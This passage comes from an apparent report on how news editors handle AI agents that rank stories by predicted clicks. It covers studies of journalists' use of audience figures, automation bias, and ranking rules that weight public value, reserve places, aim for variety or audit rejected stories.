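| Politics | 2.77 | 2.96 | 2.81 | 2.13 | 2.69 |
| Culture | 2.85 | 2.97 | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.75 |
| Service | 2.91 | 3.69 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| All | 2.85 | 3.19 | 2.88 | 2.62 | 2.89 |

Journalists were 0.57 points more willing to remove an article with a red light than one with a green light. A red light also made them more willing to remove an article than showing no figures did, but a green light did not make them significantly less willing. They were about half a point more willing to remove the service article than the politics or culture article, and they treated those two alike.

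Audience figures accounted for 4.6 percent of the variation in answers, and topic accounted for 5.9 percent. The two effects are nearly the same size, although Riemann and Ehrlich call the first small and the second medium.

The gap between red and green was widest for the political article, at 0.83 points, so the journalists did not clearly give the figures less weight for politics. The differences between topics in how much the figures mattered could be due to chance (p = 0.079), because each combination had only 28 to 42 participants.

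The experiment measured what journalists said they would do, and some of them may never decide what leaves a home page. Riemann and Ehrlich cite a 2019 study of real home pages by Mario Haim, which linked articles' popularity to how long they stayed up in American newsrooms but not in German ones.

Riemann and Ehrlich also interviewed 15 journalists at 13 private media companies. Big events such as elections usually took priority over audience figures, and stories about them stayed up even when few people clicked. In the German home-page trial by Claussen and colleagues, editors drew more clicks than the algorithm on days of surprising news.

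The interviewees said that on ordinary days they chose stories mostly on journalistic grounds, then let audience figures determine how long each one lasted. An editor at a local outlet gave an article "about an hour at most" to attract readers. This happened especially to public-affairs stories that newsrooms had covered out of duty. An editor might therefore insist on a council report in the morning meeting and drop it from the home page before lunch, yet a count of published stories would still include it.

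National outlets tended to keep socially important stories up despite low audience figures. Local outlets often removed national politics quickly because they expected readers to get it elsewhere, but they kept stories about road closures and fires regardless of clicks. Some editors took articles off the home page when they were doing well through Google, since they no longer needed a place there. Others removed a story that was doing poorly and republished it at a different hour. At some outlets, software already handled so much of the placement and removal that editors had little room to intervene.

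Many newsrooms also kept their own expensive stories up longer. That would protect a water contract investigation that took a reporter three months. It would do little for the same story written by an agent, because the story would cost almost nothing to produce and no colleague would be disappointed if editors took it down.

The interviewees may have understated how much they rely on audience figures, as Riemann and Ehrlich acknowledge.

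### Ranking a television show against unemployment

*Metrics for News*, Lamot's doctoral dissertation (2021), includes an experiment that she and Peter Van Aelst first published in 2020. In the summer of 2018, 136 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, ranked five headlines for a fictional home page. Four headlines were the same for everyone. The fifth was about either young people finding work or a popular television show, and the news was either good or bad. Some journalists also saw a copy of a Chartbeat display showing traffic to that story rising or falling.

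If the top place counts as 5 and the bottom as 1, the fifth headline averaged 3.00 with rising traffic, 2.67 without figures and 2.46 with falling traffic. The type of story had about five times as large an effect as the traffic (0.33 against 0.063 on the study's measure of effect size). Bad news also ranked higher than good news, whatever the traffic figures.

The traffic figures had little effect on the unemployment headline. The television headline averaged 1.64 without figures, 2.52 with rising traffic and 1.38 with falling traffic. It was already close to the bottom without figures, so falling traffic could not lower it much.

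Lamot and Van Aelst conclude that audience figures mainly help journalists judge stories whose news value is unclear, and that journalists have kept some autonomy. The result for the unemployment headline fits this conclusion, but a ranking has a fixed number of places. When rising traffic lifted the television headline by almost a full place, the other four headlines together had to fall by the same amount, and three of those four were hard news. An editor who never moves a council story down because of its own low clicks can still push it down by promoting a popular story.

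Neither years of experience nor how often journalists normally saw audience data made a difference to how they responded. The study used only one subject for each type of news, and a strong public broadcaster may ease commercial pressure in Flanders. Lamot adds that journalists who have to meet click targets would probably behave differently.

The two experiments seem to conflict on whether public-affairs news is protected, but they used very different stories. One used unemployment, which is plainly important. Riemann and Ehrlich deliberately chose subjects of moderate relevance, such as a café named after Putin, so that the subject would not outweigh the audience figures. Journalists may ignore low clicks when they can see that a story matters, which would explain both results. A water contract probably falls somewhere between the café and unemployment, depending on how the headline presents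 it.

### Whether the protection survives an agent's shortlist

In both experiments, journalists could see the public-affairs story and saw its popularity separately. An editor who gets six of 30 stories from an agent that ranks by predicted clicks may have neither advantage. If the water contract story ranks ninth, she won't see it and can't judge its importance.

Even if the contract story makes the shortlist, the editor could be more willing to remove it if the agent presents it as advice on cutting your water bill. That framing makes it service journalism, which the journalists in Riemann and Ehrlich's experiment were more willing to remove than political stories.

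Journalists also tend to be wary of audience figures when they recognize them. In the same survey, journalists rated these figures as important (3.96 out of 5) but mostly disagreed that they support traditional journalistic values (2.06). A list headed "today's top stories" doesn't raise the same suspicion, even if it is ordered by predicted clicks, and an editor could easily mistake the ranking for a judgment of news value.

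An editor who sees all 30 stories, with the click figures in a separate column, is working in conditions much closer to those of the Flemish experiment. She would probably put a story on a subject like unemployment near the top, whatever its click figures.

### Automation bias and anchoring

An editor who reviews an agent's shortlist may accept its choices with less scrutiny than they deserve, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an editor doesn't notice that a council vote is missing from the shortlist. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong suggestion, as when an editor leads the site with a trivial story because the agent ranked it first.

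Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. To measure it, researchers ask people for an estimate, show them some advice and ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the change in the person's estimate divided by the gap between the advice and the first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

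Suppose an editor rates the water contract 8 out of 10 for news value, sees that the agent rated it 4, and changes her rating to 6. The weight of advice is (6 − 8) ÷ (4 − 8), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own rating, and 1 would mean she adopted the agent's.

Moving halfway toward an adviser's judgment is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as you are. People typically move only about 30 percent of the way, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). An agent's score doesn't meet that condition if it is based on predicted clicks.

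Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first on their own and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7 percent of cases, its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. The AI's estimates influenced the final estimates nearly as much as the experts' own earlier ones did.

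In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when given wrong suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

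The radiologists' figures cover only cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong, while the pathologists' 7 percent probably includes many in which it was right. For a newsroom whose agent systematically ranks by something other than importance, the radiologists' figures may be the more relevant warning. But Dratsch's team taught the radiologists to trust the system and then planted an unusually high number of errors, which a real product might not do.

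In the largest recent experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers with no special expertise checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Workers corrected 82 percent of misspelled numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the accounting rules to spot.

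Something similar could happen in a final edit. Editors know their trade better than the online workers knew carbon accounting, but they will probably still catch wrong dates more often than they catch stories that follow a press release too closely.

Half of the workers had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they made fewer corrections than the others. They were no less accurate, because they also made fewer needless corrections. An editor who rejects a story has to find, read and edit a replacement, which is far more work than typing a number. The reluctance to reject could therefore be much stronger in a newsroom, although nobody has measured it there.

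*The explanation makes sense* (2026) found that people classifying news items relied more on a language model's label when it came with an explanation. They might have relied on it less if they had been able to check the claims independently. An editor may therefore be more likely to approve a story about water bills if the agent suggesting it adds "relevant to every household".

### How far these results carry over to newsrooms

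The available studies of journalists do not test how they review an agent's selection. *On Controlled Change* (2025), based on interviews in Dutch newsrooms, describes a journalist who asked ChatGPT for article ideas for the anniversary of the war in Ukraine. Some of the ten ideas ChatGPT offered were useless, but sorting through them helped the journalist refine their own. This journalist chose to ask and could ignore the answer, whereas an editor whose page has already been filled by an agent has to act to change it.

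Hagar and colleagues measured how often a model's ratings of news value matched a reporter's, so their results don't show whether seeing the model's rating would have changed the reporter's mind. At Bay City News, the editors and the agent made their selections separately.

Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, how an agent's choices affect editors. An independent panel would mark the important stories in a set of 30, and every editor would then get the same set. Some editors would start with an empty page, some with the agent's six stories, and some with those six plus a list of the other 24. The researchers would then count how many important stories each group published.

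Until someone runs such a test, the medical results suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. A tumor percentage has a correct answer, so experts can learn from their mistakes. Good editors can reasonably produce different front pages, so an editor who follows the agent too closely may never find out. The experiments also mostly measured errors of commission, where people accept a wrong suggestion they can see, whereas the main danger with a shortlist is omission, where editors miss a story the agent left out.

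Journalists might be more skeptical of software than doctors are. Among the online workers surveyed about AI a week earlier, those with a low opinion of it caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. A newsroom that put its most skeptical editor in charge of the final edit might catch more of the agent's mistakes but lose some of its good ideas.

### What makes an editor more likely to disagree

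According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. In a newsroom, the most important influences are probably how much time the editor has, what her managers measure, whether she can see other stories, and how much editors differ from one another.

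Time pressure made the pathologists lean more on the AI. They did not accept wrong advice more often when rushed, but when they did accept it, their estimates ended up further from the truth. Beck and colleagues found that workers who spent longer on the task overlooked fewer errors, after adjusting for other differences between them. But Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

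Experience seems to help people resist a machine's errors, at least in medicine. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and experienced radiologists lost less accuracy than beginners. In Flanders, experience made no difference to how journalists used traffic figures, but those figures reflected readers' behavior, not a machine's choice. Nobody has tested whether senior editors resist an agent's ranking better than junior ones.

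An editor's own targets could matter more than time or experience. If her managers judge her by clicks, she has good reason to approve a list ranked by clicks, even without automation bias. Petre's account of Gawker's traffic rankings and Christin's work on newsroom metrics suggest that this pressure depends heavily on the organization.

People can know a metric's limits and still depend on it. *The Meaning of Like* (2023) reports interviews with 18 Israeli social media editors, who understood that people often like or share news to make an impression on their friends. The editors used this knowledge to increase revenue from their social media pages.

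Paying people to be careful may not be enough to offset the pressure. Half of the online workers could earn a bonus for accuracy, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth of workers, so a stronger incentive might work better. It would also need to cover more than factual errors, because an editor rewarded only for catching those has no reason to look for missing stories.

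The best field evidence on the effect of seeing alternatives comes from recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyzes 58,765 searches for job candidates made at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software proposed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 résumés. Recruiters could review or skip the list, and either way could search the whole database themselves.

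Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women in the database who were selected by the share of men who were. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a lower ratio means women were selected less often. When recruiters reviewed the software's list of top candidates, the ratio for the list was 0.71. It was 0.79 for the candidates they contacted from the list and 0.88 for those they found by searching the database afterward. For recruiters who ignored the list and did their own searching, it was 0.81.

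Recruiters therefore corrected some of the software's skew by reviewing its list, and more by searching beyond it. A newsroom equivalent would be an editor who removes the agent's weak stories and then searches the other 24 stories for what it missed. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list first also improved the later searches, perhaps because recruiters could see what it lacked.

However, the recruiters chose when to review the list, often based on the job's difficulty and the industry, so the searches in which they reviewed it may already have differed from the others. Names, photos and gender were hidden, so the recruiters may have been correcting something other than a gender gap they had noticed. And unlike a recruiter looking for a qualified welder, an editor has no obvious keyword for finding an important story she hasn't heard of.

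Without that kind of search, people can follow a skewed recommendation very closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people shown a racially biased AI's recommendations picked the candidates it favored up to 90 percent of the time, while people without the recommendations chose equally across groups.

Editors also disagree with one another, which makes it harder to tell when one has deferred to a machine. Journalists who saw the same coffee article with the same light still typically differed by about a point on the five-point scale. Topic and audience figures together explained only 12 percent of the variation in their answers.

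This disagreement is useful to readers. Suppose five local outlets could each report the water contract, and each editor independently has a 40 percent chance of choosing it. The chance that at least one outlet runs the story is 92 percent. If all five instead publish the choices of one agent that is as likely as each editor to pick the story, the chance falls to 40 percent.

An editor's review restores the variety only if her changes to the agent's list differ from those other editors make. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who started from a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors and fewer random ones than people working alone. Real editors read one another's front pages, so 92 percent is too high. Even so, if five editors all approved the same six stories, residents would find much the same news wherever they looked.

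## Setting the agent's aims and limits before it selects

An editor at the end of the process can correct only what she sees, so some publishers build editorial judgment into the rule that ranks stories. The rule applies to every candidate story, including those no editor opens, and works the same way throughout a shift. It also gives decisions about what matters to whoever writes it, who may not be an editor.

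### Giving public value a price in clicks

The most direct method adds a second number to the predicted click rate:

score = click rate + weight × public value

Suppose public value runs from 0 to 1. A crime story has a click rate of 3 percent and a public value of 0.2. A council budget story has a click rate of 1 percent and a public value of 1. The table shows each story's score as the publisher raises the weight.

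| Weight | Crime story | Budget story | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.010 | Crime |
| 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.030 | Crime |
| 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.035 | Tie |
| 0.03 | 0.036 | 0.040 | Budget |

The budget story leads once the weight passes 0.025, which is the gap in click rates (0.02) divided by the gap in public value (0.8). Putting it in the crime story's place loses the site two clicks per 100 views. The weight sets how many clicks the publisher will give up for public value. At 0.025, that is 2.5 clicks per 100 views for one full point, and anyone who can see the weight can argue that it is too low.

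A publisher has to adjust the weight as click rates change. If a headline test raises the crime story's click rate to 4 percent, the budget story needs a weight above 0.0375 to stay ahead. If the publisher had left the weight at 0.03, the crime story would return to the top.

The Norwegian daily Aftenposten uses a more elaborate score. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked before and after the newspaper added personalization. Three of the study's six authors work for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten. In the older version, recent clicks made up 50 percent of an article's score, its click-through rate on the front page 25 percent, and recency the other 25 percent. Journalists rate each article's importance when they publish it, but that rating counts only within the recency part. The newest and most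 important story of the day could therefore earn at most 25 of 100 points for being new and important.

The personalized version added a fourth part, a prediction of each reader's interest, with a weight of 20 percent. The other parts' weights shrank, so the part containing the journalists' judgment fell from 25 to 20 percent of the score, and measures of reader behavior rose from 75 to 80 percent. Suppose a budget story scores 100 for recency and importance and 20 on everything else, while a crime story scores 50 for recency and importance and 60 on everything else. The crime story leads 57.5 to 40 under the old weights and 58 to 36 under the new ones.

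Aftenposten tested the two versions on about 58,000 subscribers using mobile phones, from November 30, 2023, to January 2, 2024. The click-through rate on articles the software placed rose from 52.4 to 60.1 percent. Almost all of that rise came from people scrolling less. The average subscriber saw 19.8 of these articles instead of 22.5, and clicked on 11.9 instead of 11.8. Holzleitner and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that readers found what they wanted sooner. But readers also saw fewer headlines, and many readers see only the headline of a council story.

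The personalized page also spread its exposure a little more evenly across the newspaper's sections, according to the concentration index that Holzleitner and colleagues used, and they conclude that it served the newspaper's editorial mission. But in their list of the most-shown sections, news about Oslo, the newspaper's home city, fell from third place to eighth, and politics fell from ninth place out of the top ten. These are ranks, so the actual losses could be small, and the count leaves out the stories that editors placed by hand. Still, giving more weight to the journalists' importance score might have protected local news and politics. Aftenposten adopted the personalized version permanently.

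### Who scores public value

Somebody also has to set each story's value, such as 1 for the budget story and 0.2 for the crime story. At Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, editorial staff do this. *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*, Hamburg Media School's interview with the broadcaster's then head of digital news development, explains that staff rate every news clip for the size of the story, its public service value and how long it will stay relevant. They use checklists with questions such as whether the story affects many people or whether the reporter went out into a community. The score determines where the clip appears in the app and on the website. Zachrison (2020), *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, presents the system as a way of empowering local editors across the country.

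The ratings had their largest effect on the reporters. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023, found that reporters spent less time at their desks and made more recordings that conveyed a sense of place, because the scheme valued such work. This influences coverage more than any final edit, since it changes which stories exist. But a checklist that favors voices from the street may undervalue an investigation into a water contract, which consists largely of reading documents at a desk. The ethnography also found that the ratings gave managers a steady flow of data for auditing and intervening in reporters' work.

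People can't rate every story when there are very many. A news exchange run by European public broadcasters takes in about 2,000 new stories a day. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, tested whether language models could score such stories on four criteria: in-depth analysis, diversity of voices, relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach to problems. Twenty-seven editors and eight models rated 30 articles, though many editors rated only some of them.

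The two best models each picked four of the editors' top five articles. (The paper gives the overlap as 75 percent, but four out of five is 80 percent.) Three models picked only two of the five, and an agent choosing at random would match about one. The models have since been superseded, and 30 articles is a small sample. The editors' averages were fairly stable, but individual editors' scores varied widely. On a diversity scale that went up to 5, one editor's average score was 0.2 and another's was 3.2. An outlet that lets a single editor set the values may get quite a different front page when another editor takes over.

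The broadcasters are now testing the system to preselect a page from thousands of articles a day. According to YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, editors can see the reasons for each score and change it, and their changes help improve the system. But the criteria suit a European exchange. The water contract would score well for analysis and badly for relevance across borders, so a local outlet that used these four criteria would be adopting someone else's idea of what the public needs.

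Audiences can set the values instead. Meese and Herbertson (2025) report in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* that the Dutch public broadcaster NPO polls thousands of people a day about the public value of programs they have watched and uses the answers as a weight in its recommendations. Only viewers can answer, so a program that nobody watched gets no rating, and click data has the same gap. Meese and Herbertson propose asking a representative national sample to rate a month of articles from an Australian news site for personal and public interest, then using software to extend the ratings to new articles. They hope to keep separate profiles for different kinds of citizen so that a majority doesn't outvote a minority. They had not yet run the survey when they published the proposal. They planned to work from headlines, pictures, bylines and dates, so raters who saw a headline about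 household bills would not learn about the missing bids either.

### Reserved places, minimum coverage and written rules

A reserved place is a position on the page that the agent does not rank. Aftenposten's editors fill the first four places by hand, plus three or four further down, and the German outlet in the home-page trial kept its first three. A budget story in a reserved place stays there however high the click rate of crime stories rises, so reservation is more reliable than a weight. It also protects shared news, because every reader sees the same stories at the top. But the method covers few stories, since up to 90 percent of Aftenposten's front page is filled automatically. It also depends on editors using the places well, and Bay City News's editors, when free to choose, picked more crime stories than the agent did.

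Some engineers who build these systems also want editors to keep that role. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study, one engineer described trying to personalize while protecting the journalistic mission "because we aren't YouTube, we aren't Instagram, we aren't TikTok." Another, however, described a non-personalized system that finds what is performing well and shows it to more people.

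Minimum coverage rules apply to categories of stories. A newsroom might require its agent to propose at least one local-government story a day, or to include a certain share of local news in every list. Aftenposten's rules guarantee a minimum number of opinion articles, among other types, in the pool from which the software chooses. Those articles must still compete for a place on the page, using a score that consists mostly of clicks.

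An agent can satisfy a category rule with the easiest story in the category. If the rule requires one local-government story, the agent can choose one about the mayor opening a playground. A rule based on an outside list, such as a register of contracts, is more useful. For example, a newsroom could tell the agent to "report every contract above $1 million that the authority awarded without rival bids." The agent then has to look for those contracts, and an editor can check the published stories against the register. However, such a rule covers only the events that somebody thought of in advance.

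A written charter gives the agent these aims and limits as instructions. Redazione Zero's charter bans whole subjects, and bans are the easiest rules to enforce because a second program can check each article for a crime or a minor's name. Priorities are harder to enforce because an instruction to put important news first leaves the model to decide what is important. Mel and Noir's editors worked from short definitions, but the eight models needed longer ones with examples and still disagreed about the top five.

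Hagar and colleagues saw the same difficulty when they wrote news values into a prompt and ran it on live articles. In a sample of 20 items, the reporter gave a 4 or 5 to only half of the items the model rated that highly, and the model gave a 4 or 5 to only half of the items the reporter did. If an agent on a general beat did no better, it would miss half the stories that deserved to lead, even with a charter telling it to lead with high-impact news. With so few items, the true figures could be much better or worse.

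Editors can also revise instructions while the agent is running. In VG X, an app from the Norwegian newspaper VG, software groups the paper's articles and videos into constantly updated summaries with almost no human involvement. Editors ask for changes in the app itself, much as they would ask a colleague, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026). The account doesn't cover how the app decides which stories come first.

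### Targets other than clicks

A publisher can also keep the optimizer and change what it maximizes. The choice matters because the same system can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 test of a new recommender at Google News with 10,000 users over 34 days. Clicks on the recommended stories rose by 30 percent, but total clicks on the site did not rise, so by that measure the recommender had only taken traffic from other parts of the page. People also visited 14 percent more often, which made the recommender useful when judged by return visits.

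Return visits are closer to what most publishers want, since a reader who feels cheated by a headline may not come back. But when a person sees 20 stories today and returns on Thursday, her return doesn't show which story brought her back. In another test that Holzleitner and colleagues review, a commercial news app took a system that had learned from clicks and added a measure of user activity, which did not improve results as much as its developers expected.

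Subscriptions have the opposite problem. They are easy to link to the article a reader had open, but rare. Suppose one in 1,000 readers of one story subscribes, and one in 2,000 readers of another. Each story would need about 25,000 readers before the better one was ahead 98 times out of 100, whereas about 400 views each were enough to separate the crime and budget stories by clicks. A local site would have to pool whole categories of stories, which again hides the exceptional council report among the dull ones. A subscription target also favors the interests of people who can pay. Holzleitner and colleagues note that journalists want a broad readership while paywalls limit it. The households most affected by higher water charges may be the least likely to subscribe.

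Readers' stated interests are another possible target, and they differ a good deal from clicks. Park compared the topics that 698 users of a news app said they liked with the topics they clicked on. The typical overlap was 0.2, where 1 means identical lists. Someone who names three topics and clicks on three, with one in common, has an overlap of 0.2, because the two lists share one of five different topics. This doesn't mean that people misreport their tastes, since for 77 percent of them the topic they clicked on most was on their list.

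Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) tried to use such preferences in a daily newsletter of Associated Press articles, which they describe in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics from "not at all" to "very," and the team merges a ranking based on these ratings with one based on clicks. It found no established way to decide how much each should count. The team also sends a short weekly survey, partly because many subscribers read only the headlines and leave no clicks. Very few answered, so a target based on surveys would follow the opinions of a small and probably unusual group.

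Publishers can also restrict which articles the agent can choose from. In a 2021 test at a popular Japanese news app, described by Holzleitner and colleagues, Iizuka and colleagues limited recommendations to articles that met a quality standard based on expert judgment and rules of thumb. Low-quality articles had often drawn many clicks, but people didn't finish them. With the limit in place, people clicked more and bought more from the advertisers. This is encouraging for publishers who fear that standards will reduce revenue. However, the standard covered how well an article was made, so a well-made celebrity profile would pass.

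### Recommenders that aim for variety

Diversity-aware recommenders choose each story partly by what else is on the list. A simple version scores stories by predicted clicks, then picks them one at a time, lowering a story's score for each story already picked on the same subject.

Suppose a page has four places, and the candidates are three crime stories at 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 percent, a sport story at 2.6 and the council budget at 1.0. Without a penalty, the page shows the three crime stories and the sport story. A penalty of half a point for each crime story already chosen changes the order but not the selection, because the last crime story still scores 1.8 after two deductions. A penalty of one point lowers its score to 0.8, and the budget story takes the fourth place.

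A recipe with a click rate of 1.1 percent would have taken that place instead of the budget story. Choosing for variety alone doesn't favor public affairs, so a publisher needs to define what the variety is for. The media law scholar Natali Helberger did so by linking recommenders to four theories of democracy, which *Diversity of What?* (2024) summarizes. On the liberal view, people should get information that suits their own interests. On the participatory view, they should get what they need to take part in public life. On the deliberative view, they should encounter opposing arguments on the same issues, and on the critical view, they should hear from groups the mainstream neglects.

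Each theory implies a different way to handle the water contract story. A liberal recommender could leave it out for someone who never reads local news. A participatory one would show it to every customer of the water authority. A deliberative one would put the authority's defense beside the criticism, and a critical one might lead with tenants who can't pay. According to the paper, the critical model is unlikely to appeal to commercial publishers.

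Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turned these ideas into measures that software can calculate. These include how a reader's recommendations compare with her past reading, how far different readers see the same stories, and how often minority voices appear. Whether a result is good or bad can depend on the theory. If two neighbors see completely different stories, a liberal recommender may be working as intended, but a participatory one has failed.

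Showing readers a variety of frames would help with stories that lose their main point. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) describes a recommender that considers how articles frame a subject, so a reader who has seen the contract as a story about bills might next get one about bidding. An operator can adjust how strongly the recommender favors a mix of frames, with a slight loss in personalization. It can only mix frames that reporters or agents have already written.

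These methods also interfere with one another. Higley and colleagues found that techniques for increasing diversity, improving fairness and reducing bias often act on the same step, the final reordering of the list, or work against one another. If a minimum rule moves the budget story up to third place and a personalization step then reorders the list, the story may drop out again. The last program to run would determine the page, despite the newsroom's coverage rule.

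### Reading a sample of the rejects

A newsroom can check any selection rule by reading some of the stories it rejected. If an agent drops 24 stories a day and software picks three of them at random for an editor to read in full, each dropped story has a 12.5 percent chance of being read.

If the agent wrongly drops one important story every day, the chance that she misses all of them over 20 working days is 0.875 to the 20th power, or about 7 percent. She therefore has a 93 percent chance of catching at least one. But on average she will catch only two or three of the 20, and the other 17 or so will stay unpublished. This kind of audit finds patterns but misses most single cases. It is also slow to find rare errors. If the agent drops one important story a week, her chance of catching any of them in 20 days is only 41 percent.

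One catch may not convince anyone that there is a pattern. The chance of at least two catches in 20 days is about 73 percent, so a newsroom should probably collect results for a month or more before changing the rule.

At this scale, the audit saves almost no time. Reading three 600-word stories takes about seven and a half minutes, and skimming all 24 takes about eight. The two checks suit different faults. Skimming finds a council budget under a plain headline, but an editor has to read a story about bills in full to find the missing bids in its ninth paragraph. Random sampling becomes essential at much larger volumes, such as the European exchange's 2,000 stories a day, which would take 11 hours to skim.

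The sample must be random, because an editor who picks her own stories will open the ones that look promising and learn little about the rest. A newsroom could add a second sample of stories with low predicted clicks and high scores for public value, where the agent's mistakes should be more common. It couldn't rely on that sample alone, because it would miss any story that the agent had wrongly given a low score for public value.

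The field test by Hagar and colleagues is the closest published example of such a check. The reporter rated a random 20 of 274 items, which was enough to show that the model undervalued practical impact and that duplicates were getting through. Neither fault would have shown up in the items the model ranked highest.

### Whether the weights survive, and whether readers stay

The clearest recorded case of values losing ground to audience figures comes from ZDF, a German public broadcaster that depends little on the market because it gets most of its money from a household fee. The usual worry is about publishers short of money, which are expected to quietly lower the weight on public value. German law requires ZDF to report on the quality of its programs, and Riemann's *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?* describes the measurement system ZDF developed in response. The system has four levels: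 how much people use a program, its quality, its effect on viewers, and whether they accept the fee.

ZDF consulted editors, outside academics and other broadcasters, but its managers made the final decisions. They chose viewing time and reach as the central measures of use. When they began testing a version for individual programs, they left out the quality level because they lacked data and wanted to keep the test simple. This hurt political programs most, because their value to society is hard to measure, while audience figures are always available. Riemann interviewed seven people in early 2024, while ZDF was still developing the system. ZDF had started with the measures that were easiest to collect and planned to add quality later.

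Weights can also lose their effect if journalists set the importance scores for their own articles. Each has a reason to score high, and once most stories get 90 out of 100, the score no longer separates them. Holzleitner and colleagues recommend regular monitoring to stop journalists gaming such measures. At Aftenposten, a data analyst, a product manager, a deputy manager from the news desk and the team behind Schibsted's recommendation software set the weights together and reviewed the results with the newsroom. A publisher that recorded who made each change to a weight and why would at least make it harder to lower one unnoticed.

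The other objection is that readers will leave if they get more council news than they want. In the earlier example, replacing the crime story with the budget story loses two thirds of the clicks in that place. If the page has ten places that each draw three clicks per 100 views, giving one to the budget story reduces total clicks by about 7 percent, and giving five to such stories reduces them by a third. Many outlets can therefore bear the loss from a few protected places, but perhaps not from a page full of them.

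Tests so far suggest that moderate changes don't drive readers away. In a 2019 test at a Dutch financial newspaper, a recommender that favored newer articles also gave readers a more varied list, and its accuracy did not change significantly. The test lasted only ten days and covered about 1,100 readers. Meese and Herbertson cite a study by Mattis and colleagues in which readers showed limited interest in extreme versions of recommenders that follow the critical model.

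Aftenposten assumes that people who read more are less likely to cancel, but Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody there has yet measured the effect on cancellations, which would take much longer than 34 days. A publisher of that size could measure it by randomly choosing half of 58,000 subscribers and giving public value more weight in selecting their news for a year. If 10 percent of the other half canceled, the test would almost certainly detect a rise to 11 percent in the chosen half.
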